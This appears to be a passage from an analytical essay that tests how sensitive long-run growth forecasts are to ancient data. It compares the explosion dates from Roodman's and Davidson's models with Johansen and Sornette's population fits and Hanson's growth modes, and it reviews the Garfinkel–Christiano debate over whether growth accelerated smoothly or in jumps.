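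The formula holds the growth rate fixed while B changes, but a real refit also changes s and the growth rate that the curve implies for today. The approximation is close here, since Roodman's refitted medians for the two versions are 2050 and 2043, seven years apart.

In the upward version, multiplying the three population figures from the earlier example by the same factors gives about 11 million people in 10,000 BCE, 356 million in 1 CE and 597 million in 1500. Growth is then 0.035 percent a year in both periods, so the ancient acceleration disappears. But in Roodman's output fit, the same changes raise B from 0.55 to 0.62. Higher ancient figures leave less growth for the long early period, so the contrast with modern growth is greater. So whether an upward revision raises or lowers B depends on which other figures change with it.

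The choice between 7.1 and 2.9 percent depends on how one interprets the slower growth since 1960, not on the ancient data. Using 7.1 percent treats the slowdown as bad luck and assumes that growth will soon return to the fitted curve. Using 2.9 percent starts from the actual economy of 2019, but still assumes that growth will speed up with the economy's size, as the curve requires. Neither assumption is safe if the slowdown reflects a lasting change, such as people choosing to have fewer children.

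The predicted date of the explosion depends on recent growth and on B, and old figures affect it mainly through B. At 2.9 percent growth, revisions to the ancient figures would have to cut B from 0.55 to about 0.21 to delay the explosion by a century. The population figures for 10,000 BCE, 1 CE and 1500 alone give almost exactly that lower value. The full fit gives a much higher B because it also includes the acceleration in growth after 1500.

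## How far the explosion date moves when the data change

The simplest way to test how much the old figures matter is to change them and refit the curve. Roodman did this for output, and Johansen and Sornette did it for population. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's at Open Philanthropy, reran Roodman's model on shorter series and built an alternative model that starts from recent growth. He wanted to know whether economic history gives any reason to rule out an AI-driven boom this century.

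Davidson's dates should be treated separately from explosion dates, because he looked for the first year in which output grows by more than 30 percent, not the year in which it becomes infinite. In Roodman's model, the median date for first exceeding 30 percent growth is 2043, four years before the explosion date.

The table lists the results, including one from Ron Nielsen, who fitted a hyperbola to world output from 1000 CE on. The values of B for Johansen and Sornette are converted from their exponent.

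| Researcher | Data | Change | B | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | GWP, 10,000 BCE–2019 | None: preferred fit, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Roodman | GWP, 10,000 BCE–2019 | Annual figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| Roodman | GWP, 1 million BCE–2019 | Three prehistoric figures added | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Roodman | GWP, 1 million BCE–2019 | Prehistoric and annual figures added | 0.52 | 2060 |
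| Roodman | GWP, 10,000 BCE–2019 | All figures lowered by their error bands | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Roodman | GWP, 10,000 BCE–2019 | All figures raised by their error bands | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Roodman | GWP, 10,000 BCE–2000 | Figures after 2000 dropped | 0.60 | 2031 |
| Roodman | GWP, 10,000 BCE–2000 | DeLong's figures used instead | 0.52 | 2022 |
| Roodman | World population, 10,000 BCE–2019 | Population in place of output | 0.56 | 2175 |
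| Roodman | World output per person, 10,000 BCE–2019 | Output per person in place of output | 1.70 | 2028 |
| Roodman | French output per person, 10,000 BCE–2019 | One leading economy in place of the world | 0.95 | 2065 |
| Davidson | GWP from 2000 BCE, 1, 1000 or 1300 CE | Earlier figures dropped | above 0 | 30% growth before 2100 |
| Davidson | GWP from 1600 or 1800 | Earlier figures dropped | above 0 | 30% growth after 2100 |
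| Davidson | GWP from 1950 | Earlier figures dropped | below 0 | None |
| Davidson | GWP from 10,000 BCE | Alternative model | – | 30% growth in 2082 |
| Davidson | GWP from 10,000 BCE | Alternative model, older data discounted | – | 30% growth in 2093 |
| Johansen and Sornette | World population, 0–1998 | Plain hyperbola | 0.53 | 2078 |
| Johansen and Sornette | World population, 0–1998 | Oscillations added | 0.72 | 2056 |
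| Johansen and Sornette | World population, 1000–1998 | Oscillations, one early figure dropped | 0.74 | 2053 |
| Johansen and Sornette | World population, 1250–1998 | Oscillations, two early figures dropped | 0.69 | 2059 |
| Johansen and Sornette | World population, 1500–1998 | Oscillations, three early figures dropped | 0.70 | 2058 |
| Johansen and Sornette | World population, 0–1999 | Oscillations, one recent figure added | 0.68 | 2062 |
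| Johansen and Sornette | World population, 0–1990 | Oscillations, one recent figure dropped | 0.81 | 2043 |
| Johansen and Sornette | World population, 0–1980 | Oscillations, two recent figures dropped | 0.80 | 2043 |
| Johansen and Sornette | World population, 0–1970 | Oscillations, three recent figures dropped | 0.83 | 2034 |
| Nielsen | GWP from 1000 CE | Earlier figures left out | 1 | 1972 |

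### Removing the oldest figures

Roodman's longest series starts with Deevey's population guesses for one million, 300,000 and 25,000 BCE, each multiplied by $400 per person. Dropping them delays the explosion by 6 years with one figure per decade after 1950, and by 13 years with annual figures. Growth in those early intervals was almost zero, so including them sharpens the contrast with modern growth and raises B. Roodman left them out of the preferred fit because people probably developed language only 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, and before that ideas could not spread in the way the theory assumes.

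The three figures hardly affect the forecast, but they greatly change what the model implies about the past. Fitted to the whole million years with annual modern figures, the model gives an economy of the original size a 98 percent chance of never exploding. In the preferred fit, an economy the size of the world's in 10,000 BCE is practically certain to explode eventually. The median explosion year is 1527, with a standard error of more than 3,000 years. When the same fit is started from 2019, the standard error is 8 years, so most of the forecast's apparent precision comes from starting at a known, modern level of output.

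Johansen and Sornette's population dates are just as insensitive to early figures. To a hyperbola they added swings that get shorter as the explosion approaches:

population = a + (years left)^(−1/B) × [b + c × cos(ω × log(years left) + φ)]

Here a, b, c, ω and φ are constants that set the height and timing of the curve and its swings. In the fitted curves, each swing is a little over a third as long as the one before. Dropping the figures for the years 0, 1000 and 1250 one after another moved the explosion date by at most three years in either direction.

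Davidson removed much more of the early data. When he started the output series in 1300 or earlier, Roodman's model still gave a better than even chance of 30 percent growth by 2100. When he started it in 1600 or 1800, the chance fell below even, although the fitted curve still exploded eventually. Models of this kind fitted only to data from 1950 on usually show growth slowing and output leveling off. The delay grows because each cut gives the slowdown after 1950 more influence over the fit.

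So Roodman's model predicts an explosion this century only if the data include some figures from before 1600, but they need not include any from before 1300. A forecaster could therefore drop every ancient figure and most of the medieval ones, though Davidson points out that this would also discard whatever information they contain.

A forecast can also be insensitive to old data because the forecaster has fixed B, as Nielsen's date shows. If B is 1, the growth equation makes 1 divided by output fall along a straight line, and two output figures are enough to find the year when it reaches zero. Roodman's series has output of $120 billion in 1000 and $5,318 billion in 1950, which puts that year at 1972, the year Nielsen found. Doubling the figure for 1000 moves the date only to 1995. No plausible revision of medieval output would have made a forecast with B at 1 accurate, because growth since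 1950 has been too slow.

### Revising the old figures

In his main test of bad data, Roodman raises or lowers every output figure by its HYDE error band, multiplying it by e^h or e^(−h), where h is again the width of the band as a fraction of the estimate. This moves the explosion date by only three or four years. Davidson relied on this test when he wrote that uncertain data do not much affect the predictions. He added that Roodman had also tried several different datasets and that the median never moved by as much as five years. The shift does stay below five years for the error bands, but not for the other changes in the table.

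Raising or lowering all the old figures together is also a mild test, because it changes the level of ancient output far more than it changes growth between one old date and the next. From 10,000 BCE to 1 CE, for example, raising the figures lowers annual growth by only 0.0025 percentage points. The effect on growth is much larger if one old figure is too high and another is too low.

A hyperbola through just three of Roodman's output figures, for 10,000 BCE, 1 CE and 2019, shows the difference. The next table gives the effect of multiplying the two older figures by 2.7 and 2.1, the same factors as in Roodman's test, first together and then one at a time.

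| Figures raised | B | Explosion date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 2117 |
| 10,000 BCE and 1 CE | 0.48 | 2135 |
| 10,000 BCE only | 0.61 | 2050 |
| 1 CE only | 0.36 | 2265 |

Raising only the earlier figure brings the explosion forward by 67 years, and raising only the later one delays it by 148 years. Raising both delays it by just 18 years because the two effects largely cancel, so the date looks stable.

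A fit to three points exaggerates how far one bad figure can move the explosion date. The preferred fit uses 36 figures and would treat most of the jump around a single odd one as a random shock. But compilers' mistakes often affect several neighboring dates, as an undercount of Asia around 1 CE would. A better test would draw a separate error for each region and period, refit the model thousands of times and report the spread of explosion dates. Roodman's two versions of the data, one with every figure high and the other with every figure low, don't show that spread.

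Switching to DeLong's output series is a different kind of revision, because DeLong estimated early incomes from population growth. With both series stopped in 2000, the switch lowers B from 0.60 to 0.52 but brings the explosion forward from 2031 to 2022, a date that has already passed. A lower B would normally mean a longer wait, so the years-left formula implies that the curve's growth rate in 2000 rose from roughly 5.4 to 8.8 percent. The most likely reason is DeLong's adjustment for new goods, which adds a factor of four to growth after 1800. If so, the nine-year difference has little to do with the ancient incomes that Roodman had meant to test.

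### How much the old figures count

Roodman tested the old figures and also gave them less weight in every fit, down to a third of full weight for 10,000 BCE. The formula for the weights, 1/(1 + 2h²), is based on how measurement error affects the comparison between two dates.

In a simple random process, the fit compares the square of each change in output with its variance, the average squared change that chance would produce. Errors in the two figures make larger changes likely even if nothing happened in between. If each error has a typical size of h times output Y, and the two are independent, they add about 2h²Y² to the variance. Roodman used Y² as a rough substitute for the variance due to chance alone, which gives

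weight = Y² / (Y² + 2h²Y²) = 1 / (1 + 2h²)

That substitute is generous to the old data, because it treats random swings of about 100 percent between one date and the next as normal. In Roodman's own preferred fit, the typical random swing over the two centuries before 1 CE is only about 21 percent. Putting that into the same argument, with HYDE's h of 0.75, gives

weight for 1 CE = 0.21² / (0.21² + 2 × 0.75²) = 0.04

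Roodman's formula gives a weight of 0.47. If HYDE's band covers two typical errors instead of one, the weight is about 0.14, still less than a third of Roodman's. One argument for a higher weight is that when two neighboring figures share an error, the growth rate between them is more accurate than either figure. But a reader who took the error bands at face value and treated the errors as independent would give the ancient figures much less weight than the preferred fit does.

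Giving a false figure a very low weight would make the fitted curve depend less on that figure and more on data from after 1500, but it would not correct the figure.

### The years since 1950

Replacing the one-per-decade figures after 1950 with annual ones delays the projected explosion by 26 years, from 2047 to 2073. In the series that starts in one million BCE, the delay is 19 years. Both delays are several times larger than the effect of the error bands, even though only the best data in the series change.

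The preferred fit has 35 intervals between dates, 7 of them after 1950. With annual figures, there are 97 intervals, 69 of them after 1950. If the diffusion model described growth correctly, the extra figures would add information without distorting the result. Roodman suspects that it doesn't at such short intervals. Output may fall in a recession and then recover toward a trend, but the model doesn't include this kind of recovery. Slow growth after a boom then counts as evidence that larger economies grow more slowly, which lowers the estimate of B.

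The way the model handles shocks probably contributes too. The typical random change in a year, as a share of output, is

σ × Y^(B/2)

so shocks get proportionally larger as the economy grows. With Roodman's preferred constants, the typical shock in 2000 is about 8 percentage points. Actual growth stayed between −0.7 and 7.3 percent in every year from 1951 to 2019. A fit to annual figures has to accommodate all those calm years, and a lower B is one way to do it. With one figure per decade, there are far fewer observations to show how steady growth has been.

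The next table shows what each of the four fits implies about growth in 2019, when output actually grew by 2.9 percent.

| Series | Figures after 1950 | Implied growth in 2019 | Explosion date |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE | One per decade | 7.1% | 2047 |
| From 10,000 BCE | Annual | 4.4% | 2073 |
| From 1 million BCE | One per decade | 8.5% | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE | Annual | 4.9% | 2060 |

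The annual fits come closer to the actual rate but are still too high. For the series from 10,000 BCE, the lower B accounts for only about 7 of the 26 years of delay, and the lower growth rate accounts for the rest. The choice between 2047 and 2073 depends on what Roodman described as a mild preference for using one figure per decade in the recent data.

Ending the series before the 2010 and 2019 figures also brings the explosion date forward, by 16 years to 2031. Raising the whole ancient series by its error bands brings it forward by only four years.

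The population forecasts have receded in the same way. Von Foerster's curve of 1960 put the explosion 66 years ahead. Johansen and Sornette's fits show what happened as later figures came in:

| Last population figure | Explosion date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| 1999 | 2062 | 62 |

The predicted wait for the population explosion was almost as long at the end of these 30 years as at the beginning. If population had followed one hyperbola, the date would have stayed the same and the wait would have shrunk from 64 years to 34. The output forecast behaves similarly, putting the explosion 31 years ahead with data to 2000 and 28 years ahead with data to 2019. A wait that hardly shrinks is typical of a quantity whose growth rate has stopped rising.

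### Population and income per person

Roodman's population fit separates the effect of recent growth almost completely from the effect of B, because its B of 0.56 is practically the same as for output. It puts the explosion in 2175, 128 years later than the output fit does, because it implies growth of 1.2 percent in 2019, close to the actual rate, while the output fit implies 7.1 percent. Two series that share nearly all their ancient data can therefore give dates more than a century apart.

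The fits to income per person describe the past badly. World income per person barely changed for thousands of years and then shot up, and matching that rise requires a B of 1.70. When the model starts from the 10,000 BCE income of $400, its median run explodes in 6822 BCE. The fit to the French series, which uses the world figures for its two earliest dates, explodes in 6674 BCE.

When started from 2019 instead, the fits to income per person give explosion dates of 2028 for the world and 2065 for France. The world fit implies that income per person was growing by about 7.7 percent a year in 2019, when it actually grew by 1.8 percent. Roodman considers the model less suitable for these series because a society reinvests its output, not its output per person. That is a good reason to give these dates little weight and not to count them as support for an explosion before 2100. Davidson did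 count them when he noted that other data series move the date by only a few decades, but he did not mention the population result, which moves it well past 2100.

The three world forecasts also contradict one another. Output is population times output per person, so if output per person became infinite in 2028, total output would become infinite that year too. But the fit to total output predicts that this will happen 19 years later.

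### Starting from recent growth

Davidson's alternative, the growth multiplier model, drops the assumption that growth will soon return to the fitted curve. It starts from growth of about 3.5 percent, the average over the previous 20 years, and adjusts that rate according to how much growth has tended to change as the economy expanded.

Davidson divided history into periods in which output grew 1.6-fold, however long that took, and calculated the average growth rate in each. Dividing each rate by the one before gives a list of multipliers. If growth was 2 percent in one period and 3 percent in the next, the multiplier is 1.5. To make a forecast, the model picks a multiplier from the list at random, applies it to the latest growth rate, calculates how long the next 1.6-fold increase will take, and repeats. Thousands of such runs give a spread of dates.

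Historically, the growth rate has risen by about 40 percent each time output doubled, which corresponds to a B of about 0.49. A version without chance is easy to follow by hand:

| Doubling of output after 2019 | Growth during it | Years it takes | Year completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.5% | 20 | 2039 |
| Second | 4.9% | 14 | 2054 |
| Third | 6.9% | 10 | 2064 |
| Fourth | 9.6% | 8 | 2072 |
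| Fifth | 13.4% | 6 | 2077 |
| Sixth | 18.8% | 4 | 2081 |
| Seventh | 26.4% | 3 | 2084 |

After the seventh doubling, growth passes 30 percent. Davidson's full model has a median of 2082, about 40 years later than Roodman's. Nearly all of that delay comes from the lower starting rate, because growth speeds up by similar amounts in the two models.

When this model's multipliers are multiplied together, every growth rate cancels except the first and the last. An error in a middle figure, such as the one for 1 CE, therefore hardly changes the average multiplier, though it widens the spread of possible dates by raising some multipliers and lowering others. An error in the earliest growth rate does change the average, and that rate depends on the figures from 10,000 to about 4000 BCE. Published estimates of the population in 5000 BCE range from 5 to 20 million.

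Davidson also discounted old data because growth may work differently now. Roodman's weighting instead depends on how inaccurate the figures are, but even an accurate figure for 3000 BCE might be a poor guide to an industrial economy. With a discount factor of 0.9, evidence from when output was half as large counts 0.9 times as much, evidence from when it was a quarter as large counts 0.9² times as much, and so on. The next table shows the effect on the median date. Its last column repeats the calculation with periods in which output doubles.

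| Discount factor | Weight of 1820 | Weight of 3000 BCE | Delay, 1.6-fold periods | Delay, doubling periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 74% | 49% | 4 years | 1 year |
| 0.9 | 53% | 23% | 10 years | 4 years |
| 0.85 | 38% | 10% | 21 years | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 26% | 4% | 46 years | 19 years |

Davidson preferred a factor of 0.9, which gives a median of 2093, and rejected factors of 0.8 or lower because they let the last 50 years dominate a much longer forecast. That objection is reasonable if more output still leads to more people, but anyone who thinks falling birth rates ended that mechanism would want a steep discount. Davidson allowed that even 0.9 might give too much weight to the time when the mechanism still operated. With a factor of 0.7, the delay is 190 years if history is divided into 1.6-fold periods and 34 years if it is divided into doublings, so this arbitrary choice matters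 more than most of the disputes about ancient populations.

In the preferred version, there is a 10 percent chance that growth reaches 30 percent by 2036 and a 15 percent chance that it never does. Davidson thought the model gave too much weight to recent growth and Roodman's gave too little, and that the best forecast from past data alone would lie between the two.

### What the margins of error leave out

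Roodman's explosion date of 2047 has a standard error of 8 years, assuming the diffusion model is right. That error does not include uncertainty about whether to use annual figures or whether to fit output or population. Switching to annual figures is enough to move the date by more than three standard errors.

The assumption also fails one of Roodman's checks. In the diffusion model, whether growth beats the forecast in one interval should not help predict whether it does so in the next. But in all four fits to output, Roodman found that growth tended to stay above or below the forecast over consecutive intervals. Such data contain less independent information than the fit assumes, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than 8 years.

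The margin in Johansen and Sornette's forecast of 2052, give or take 10 years, has a different origin. It is the range of their refits, which run from 2043 to 2062 once they set aside a 2034 result as out of line with the others. Each refit estimates seven constants from no more than 19 population figures. The oscillations reduce the typical error of the fit by a factor of about four, but extra constants almost always improve a fit, and the same formula had a second solution that put the date at 2079, well outside the stated range.

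They found support in the Dow Jones share index, which the Foundation for the Study of Cycles had extended back to 1790. They fitted a more elaborate version of the formula to this longer series. The best fit gave 2053, two that were almost as good gave 2046 and 2067, and two poorer ones that still met their criteria gave 2007 and 2009. They also reported that world output was consistent with the same date, but there they had chosen dates of 2040, 2050 and 2060 in advance and checked that the curves looked reasonable.

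Comparing Roodman's and Davidson's models gives a better idea of the uncertainty. Both use the same output series and assume that growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger. Roodman's model gives an 80 percent range of 2034 to 2065 for the first year of 30 percent growth. Davidson's model, without discounting old data, gives a range of 2035 to 2870.

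## Whether the data can tell steady acceleration from a few jumps

Roodman's and Davidson's forecasts both assume that the growth rate tends to rise with the size of the economy. Roodman tested this against constant exponential growth and rejected the exponential, but hardly anyone believes the growth rate stayed the same for twelve thousand years. A more serious alternative is that the growth rate held roughly steady for long periods and jumped between them, or that it changed only once, around the Industrial Revolution. Fitting a hyperbola to either pattern would still give a positive B. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel imagines a world with no growth before 1700 and steady 2 percent growth afterwards. A regression on that world's figures gives a B clearly above zero, although growth never depended on size.

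### Hanson's growth modes

The best-known model of jumps comes from the economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised in 2000. Hanson added up four exponential curves:

output = a₁·2^(t/d₁) + a₂·2^(t/d₂) + a₃·2^(t/d₃) + a₄·2^(t/d₄)

Each term is a growth mode, such as hunting or farming. The constant d is its doubling time, and a sets its size at a chosen starting date. A new mode is too small to notice at first, but it doubles faster than the others and eventually makes up most of the economy. Total growth then settles at the new mode's rate, even though no mode has sped up.

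Hanson fitted this to 54 output figures, mostly DeLong's, going back to two million BCE. Four modes require eight constants. A second version also has eight, but uses them for three modes and two transitions. It combines an old mode x with a new mode y as

output = (x^c + y^c)^(1/c)

If c is 1, this is a plain sum. A larger c makes the switch more abrupt, and a c close to 0 makes it very slow.

| Mode | Doubling time, four modes | Largest from | Doubling time, three modes | Largest from |
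|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson could not say what the unnamed mode was. It seems to be there only because a plain sum would otherwise make the move from farming to industry too sudden. In the second version, c is 2.4 for the start of farming and 0.094 for the start of industry, so the transition to industry is extremely gradual, and industry overtakes farming only in 2020. Growth therefore accelerates for centuries around the Industrial Revolution even in the leading model of jumps.

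The slowdown since 1960 is a problem for this model too. When two modes are equal in size, the economy grows at the average of their rates. For 2020, that average is about 5.5 percent a year. DeLong's adjustment for new goods accounts for roughly 0.7 points of that, and the remaining 4.8 percent is well above the actual average of 3.7 percent from 2000 to 2019.

### How well the modes fit

Hanson reports an average error of 1.8 percent for the four modes and 1.7 percent for the three, against 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. These percentages probably refer to the logarithm of output, which Hanson fitted. If so, a typical miss for the ancient figures is more like 30 or 40 percent of output. The two small errors can't plausibly be percentages of output itself. In DeLong's figures, output grows 1.9-fold from 1 to 1000 CE, while Hanson's four modes imply 2.2-fold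 growth, so the fit must miss DeLong's figure for at least one of those years by 7 percent or more.

Misses of that size are smaller than the uncertainty in the figures, since published population totals for 1 CE differ by a factor of 2.4. A close fit is therefore weak evidence for the modes. The modes also have eight constants, while the hyperbola has at most three, and a curve with more constants nearly always fits the data more closely.

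The comparison is also somewhat circular. Hanson's farming mode, with its doubling time of about 900 years, partly reproduces the steady growth that McEvedy and Jones assumed for 4000 to 1000 BCE, while the speed-up they assumed for the Iron Age makes a hyperbola fit better.

The estimate for the hunting mode rests on even less evidence. Hanson replaced Deevey's prehistoric guesses with a population of about 10,000 in two million BCE. Growing from that to 4 million in 10,000 BCE takes 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years, which is Hanson's result. But the 10,000 figure comes from genetics, and Roodman objects that it describes the breeding population from which people today descend, not everyone then alive. Hanson's only other figure from before 10,000 BCE is half a million people, from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman multiplied the paper's land area by its population density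 and got nearly 10 million. When Roodman wrote to Weiss about the discrepancy, Weiss readily supposed that the paper contained an error.

Hanson also tried forecasting output in 2000 using only figures up to 1900. The four-mode version predicted 35-fold growth, close to the 37-fold growth in DeLong's series, but the three-mode version, which Hanson prefers, predicted only 22-fold growth.

### What Roodman's model failed to forecast

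Roodman tested the diffusion model in a similar way. He fitted it to output figures up to 1700, simulated 10,000 possible histories from there to 1820, and checked where the actual figure fell among them. Output in 1820 was $741 billion, higher than in 95 percent of the simulations. He repeated this for other dates, each time using only the earlier figures. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the model was by then fitted to data that included the fast growth before 1820. The four figures since 1990 were all low compared with the simulations, because recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

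Three results in a row fell above the 90th percentile. If the model were right, the 14 results Roodman plotted should be spread evenly and independently between 0 and 100 percent, and such a run would appear among them only about 1 percent of the time. A single result at the 95th percentile is weaker evidence against the model, since it should happen one time in twenty. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

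One would expect high results followed by low ones if the Industrial Revolution moved the world from slow growth to a faster but steady rate. The same pattern would also fit an economy that was accelerating until birth rates fell. The test shows that this version of hyperbolic growth leaves something out, but it does not show that a model of jumps would do better, because Roodman did not run the same test on one.

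The test also cannot settle whether farming brought an earlier jump, because the fits for dates before about 1500 often failed with so few figures left. Errors in the ancient data could also affect the later results. If the atlas's population for 1 CE is too low, there was less acceleration before 1700 than Roodman's series shows. A model fitted to corrected figures would probably forecast slower growth after 1700, and the actual output of 1820 would look even more like a break.

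### Garfinkel's case and Roodman's reply

Garfinkel looked for acceleration before the Industrial Revolution and found almost no evidence of it. He regressed population growth on population, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding later data points one at a time. B, which measures how growth changes with population, did not become significantly greater than zero until about 1750. With data up to 1700, its confidence interval ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

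That regression gave a 5,000-year interval the same weight as a 50-year one. When Garfinkel gave longer intervals more weight, B was significantly positive for most of the period, but mainly because of the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Without that interval, the regression again showed no acceleration until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

That interval matters so much because growth in the atlas's world totals jumps from 0.004 to 0.071 percent a year after 5000 BCE, around the spread of farming. Growth then barely rises, to 0.075 percent a year between 1 and 1700. The typical population after 1 CE was about 11 times that of the previous five thousand years, yet growth was only 7 percent faster, which gives a B of about 0.03. These figures seem to fit a jump better than a smooth curve. But they include the disputed total for 1 CE and the even less reliable one for 5000 BCE, so they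 can't establish a jump either.

Garfinkel concluded that there is very little evidence for hyperbolic growth and that a one-off transition fits the data at least as well. He added that people know little about growth rates before modern times. He trusted the archaeological series more than the atlas, but it did not change his overall judgment.

In reply, Roodman objected to the hypothesis Garfinkel was testing. Garfinkel had defined hyperbolic growth as a growth rate proportional to size, which means a B of 1, but any B above 0 eventually leads to an explosion. Between 10,000 BCE and 1700, population in the atlas rises about 150-fold. With a B of 1, the growth rate should rise 150-fold too, but with Roodman's 0.55 it should rise only 16-fold, which is much easier to miss in poor data.

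Roodman is right about this, and Garfinkel agreed, explaining that he had started with a B of 1 and only partly rewritten the essay. The correction weakens any claim that the early figures rule out hyperbolic growth, because Garfinkel's interval for the years up to 1700 includes values such as 0.2 and 0.4. The interval also includes zero, so the correction does not provide the missing evidence for hyperbolic growth.

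Roodman also asked for an explicit model of the errors. A researcher who writes

population = curve + error

and says nothing more about the error can make any curve fit, even one shaped like the Manhattan skyline, because the error absorbs whatever the curve misses. The usual remedy is to assume that the errors are independent of one another and average zero. A wrong curve then gives itself away, because it misses in the same direction many times in a row. Roodman pointed out that Kremer had run checks of this kind and that Garfinkel's criticism of Kremer's regressions had not dealt with them.

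Garfinkel accepted this too, but said that with data this bad he would give little weight to a result that depends on how one models the noise. That is sensible for the years before 1500, because no simple error model describes figures that compilers interpolated, copied or chose to fit a curve. Roodman himself allowed that, with data this poor, elaborate mathematics might offer no more insight than an informal argument, and he thought it quite plausible that growth had accelerated in episodes.

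Some of the disagreement came from different aims. Garfinkel mainly wanted to test Kremer's explanation of the Industrial Revolution. Every theory predicts that growth rose after 1700, so only the earlier figures can separate Kremer's theory from its rivals. Roodman was extrapolating, so it made sense to use the post-1700 data, which are the best available and affect his explosion date more than the earlier figures do.

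### Christiano's appeal to prior beliefs

Christiano accepted that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE are unreliable, but said that discarding them mostly returns people to what they had reason to believe beforehand. Discarding them removes some evidence for continuous acceleration, but also some evidence against it, because the figures show slower growth in those centuries than a hyperbola would predict. He thought those prior beliefs favored continuous acceleration with a good deal of randomness.

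Christiano doubted the model with three exponential periods partly because it is less simple. It needs a growth rate for each period and a date for each jump. Those numbers could have taken many values, so any particular combination starts out less probable than a particular version of a model with fewer constants. Christiano also thought that three exponentials fit the period after 1500 terribly, since the growth rate rose over several centuries instead of switching from one value to another.

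Finally, he asked why anyone considers jumps at all. He suspected that the idea comes from a popular belief that farming and industry were revolutions, and that this belief rests on guesswork, as the ancient figures do. If so, Garfinkel could not reasonably reject the ancient figures while relying on the idea of jumps.

The argument about simplicity is sound, but it is only a reason to favor continuous acceleration before considering the later data. Those data can weaken the case for it, and Roodman's simple model fits the nineteenth and late twentieth centuries poorly. Garfinkel also disputed the point about the years after 1500, arguing that a transition between two kinds of economy could take several centuries and need not look like the sum of two exponential curves. A gradual rise would therefore fit his view as well. He added that the exact shape of the rise is uncertain, since most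 population figures before 1800 are still guesses, and that the arrival of American crops in the Old World may have caused an unusual surge.

Garfinkel partly answered the charge of folklore. He named several differences between farming and industrial societies, such as farming societies' dependence on plants and animals for energy, slow transport, and lack of organized research. Historians know about these differences from evidence other than world population totals. He also cited the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that expanding trade raised English wages, which made labor-saving machines worth inventing where coal was cheap.

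Christiano replied that a long list of causes makes a jump less likely unless something explains why they all changed together. If they changed at different times, he argued, growth would have accelerated gradually. Garfinkel said we can know the causes changed within a few centuries of each other without knowing why, and that historians often describe one as leading to the next. He also conceded that coal mattered little before the nineteenth century, so it cannot explain the faster growth from 1500 to 1800.

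They also weighed the evidence differently. Christiano expects growth to change on a timescale set by how long the economy takes to double. In Roodman's series, output doubles 7.4 times between 10,000 BCE and 1500 and 7.1 times between 1500 and 2000, so Christiano treats the two periods as about equally informative. Someone who counts in doublings this way will see acceleration through much of the record. If jumps are instead equally likely in any century, the 11,500 years before 1500 deserve far more weight than the 500 after it, and the record looks like a very long flat stretch with a rise at the end.

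By the end, Garfinkel's and Christiano's views were fairly close. Garfinkel leaned toward a transition but called the two views at least comparably plausible. He thought the most likely alternative to hyperbolic growth was irregular growth in each era, up to some rough maximum rate, rather than a series of neat exponentials. Christiano said he could conclude from historical trends only that another acceleration might or might not come.

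### Evidence from outside the ancient series

Some acceleration is certain, however bad the ancient figures are. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, a review of Davidson's report, the economist Benjamin Jones calls the data from before the nineteenth century low-quality but relies on Lant Pritchett's 1997 argument that incomes cannot have been rising at modern rates for long, because people below a minimum income cannot survive. Maddison put English income at about $1,900 around 1820. If it had grown before then at 1.7 percent a year, the American average since, it would have been at his subsistence level of $400 only about 90 years earlier.

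The same reasoning works for population, which grew by about 0.32 percent a year between 1500 and 1900. If it had always grown at that rate, the 438 million people of 1500 would have descended from a single couple living around 4500 BCE, when people had already settled every continent except Antarctica. Growth must therefore have been slower for much of the time before 1500. But the argument cannot show when growth sped up or how smoothly, and Benjamin Jones takes no position on either question.

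Economists have also looked for jumps in productivity. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence against exponential productivity growth in the United States. In the paper's preferred model, productivity rises by a similar amount each year instead of a similar percentage, so its growth rate falls as it gets higher. Philippon's earlier paper, *Additive Growth* (2023), applied the idea to the more distant past and found straight-line growth that became steeper around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

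These results count against a hyperbola in productivity within each stretch, but not necessarily over the long run. Kremer's theory still gives a B of about two thirds if inventions add fixed amounts to technology, as long as a larger population produces more of them. Three changes of slope in under 300 years also look more like a rough version of gradual acceleration than a one-off revolution. The 2023 paper leaves open how often such breaks occur and how large they are, according to The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history of technology.

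Whether growth looks smooth or jumpy depends partly on how finely it is measured. In the comments on Garfinkel's essay, the historian Anton Howes argued that every invention gives a boost that eventually runs out, as the tractor's does once nearly every farm that can use one has one. Growth looks exponential when such boosts come close together and stagnant when they are far apart. The ancient figures are centuries apart and uncertain by a factor of two, so a run of small jumps would be impossible to tell from a smooth rise.

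### Why jumps need not mean a calm future

If past growth came in jumps, another jump may follow. Hanson assumed that the next growth mode would differ from industry by about as much as earlier modes differed from one another. In the three-mode version, each new mode grew roughly 150 to 250 times faster than the one before. Dividing industry's 6.3-year doubling time by those factors gives an economy that doubles every one to two weeks. The four-mode version gives a doubling time between about 18 days and four years.

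Hanson's dates for the next growth mode range from 1976 to 2120. If the industrial mode lasts through as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Comparison with a still earlier mode, the growth of animal brains, gives 2072. Another way of counting gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Because they rest on so few past transitions, these dates are closer to illustrations than to forecasts.

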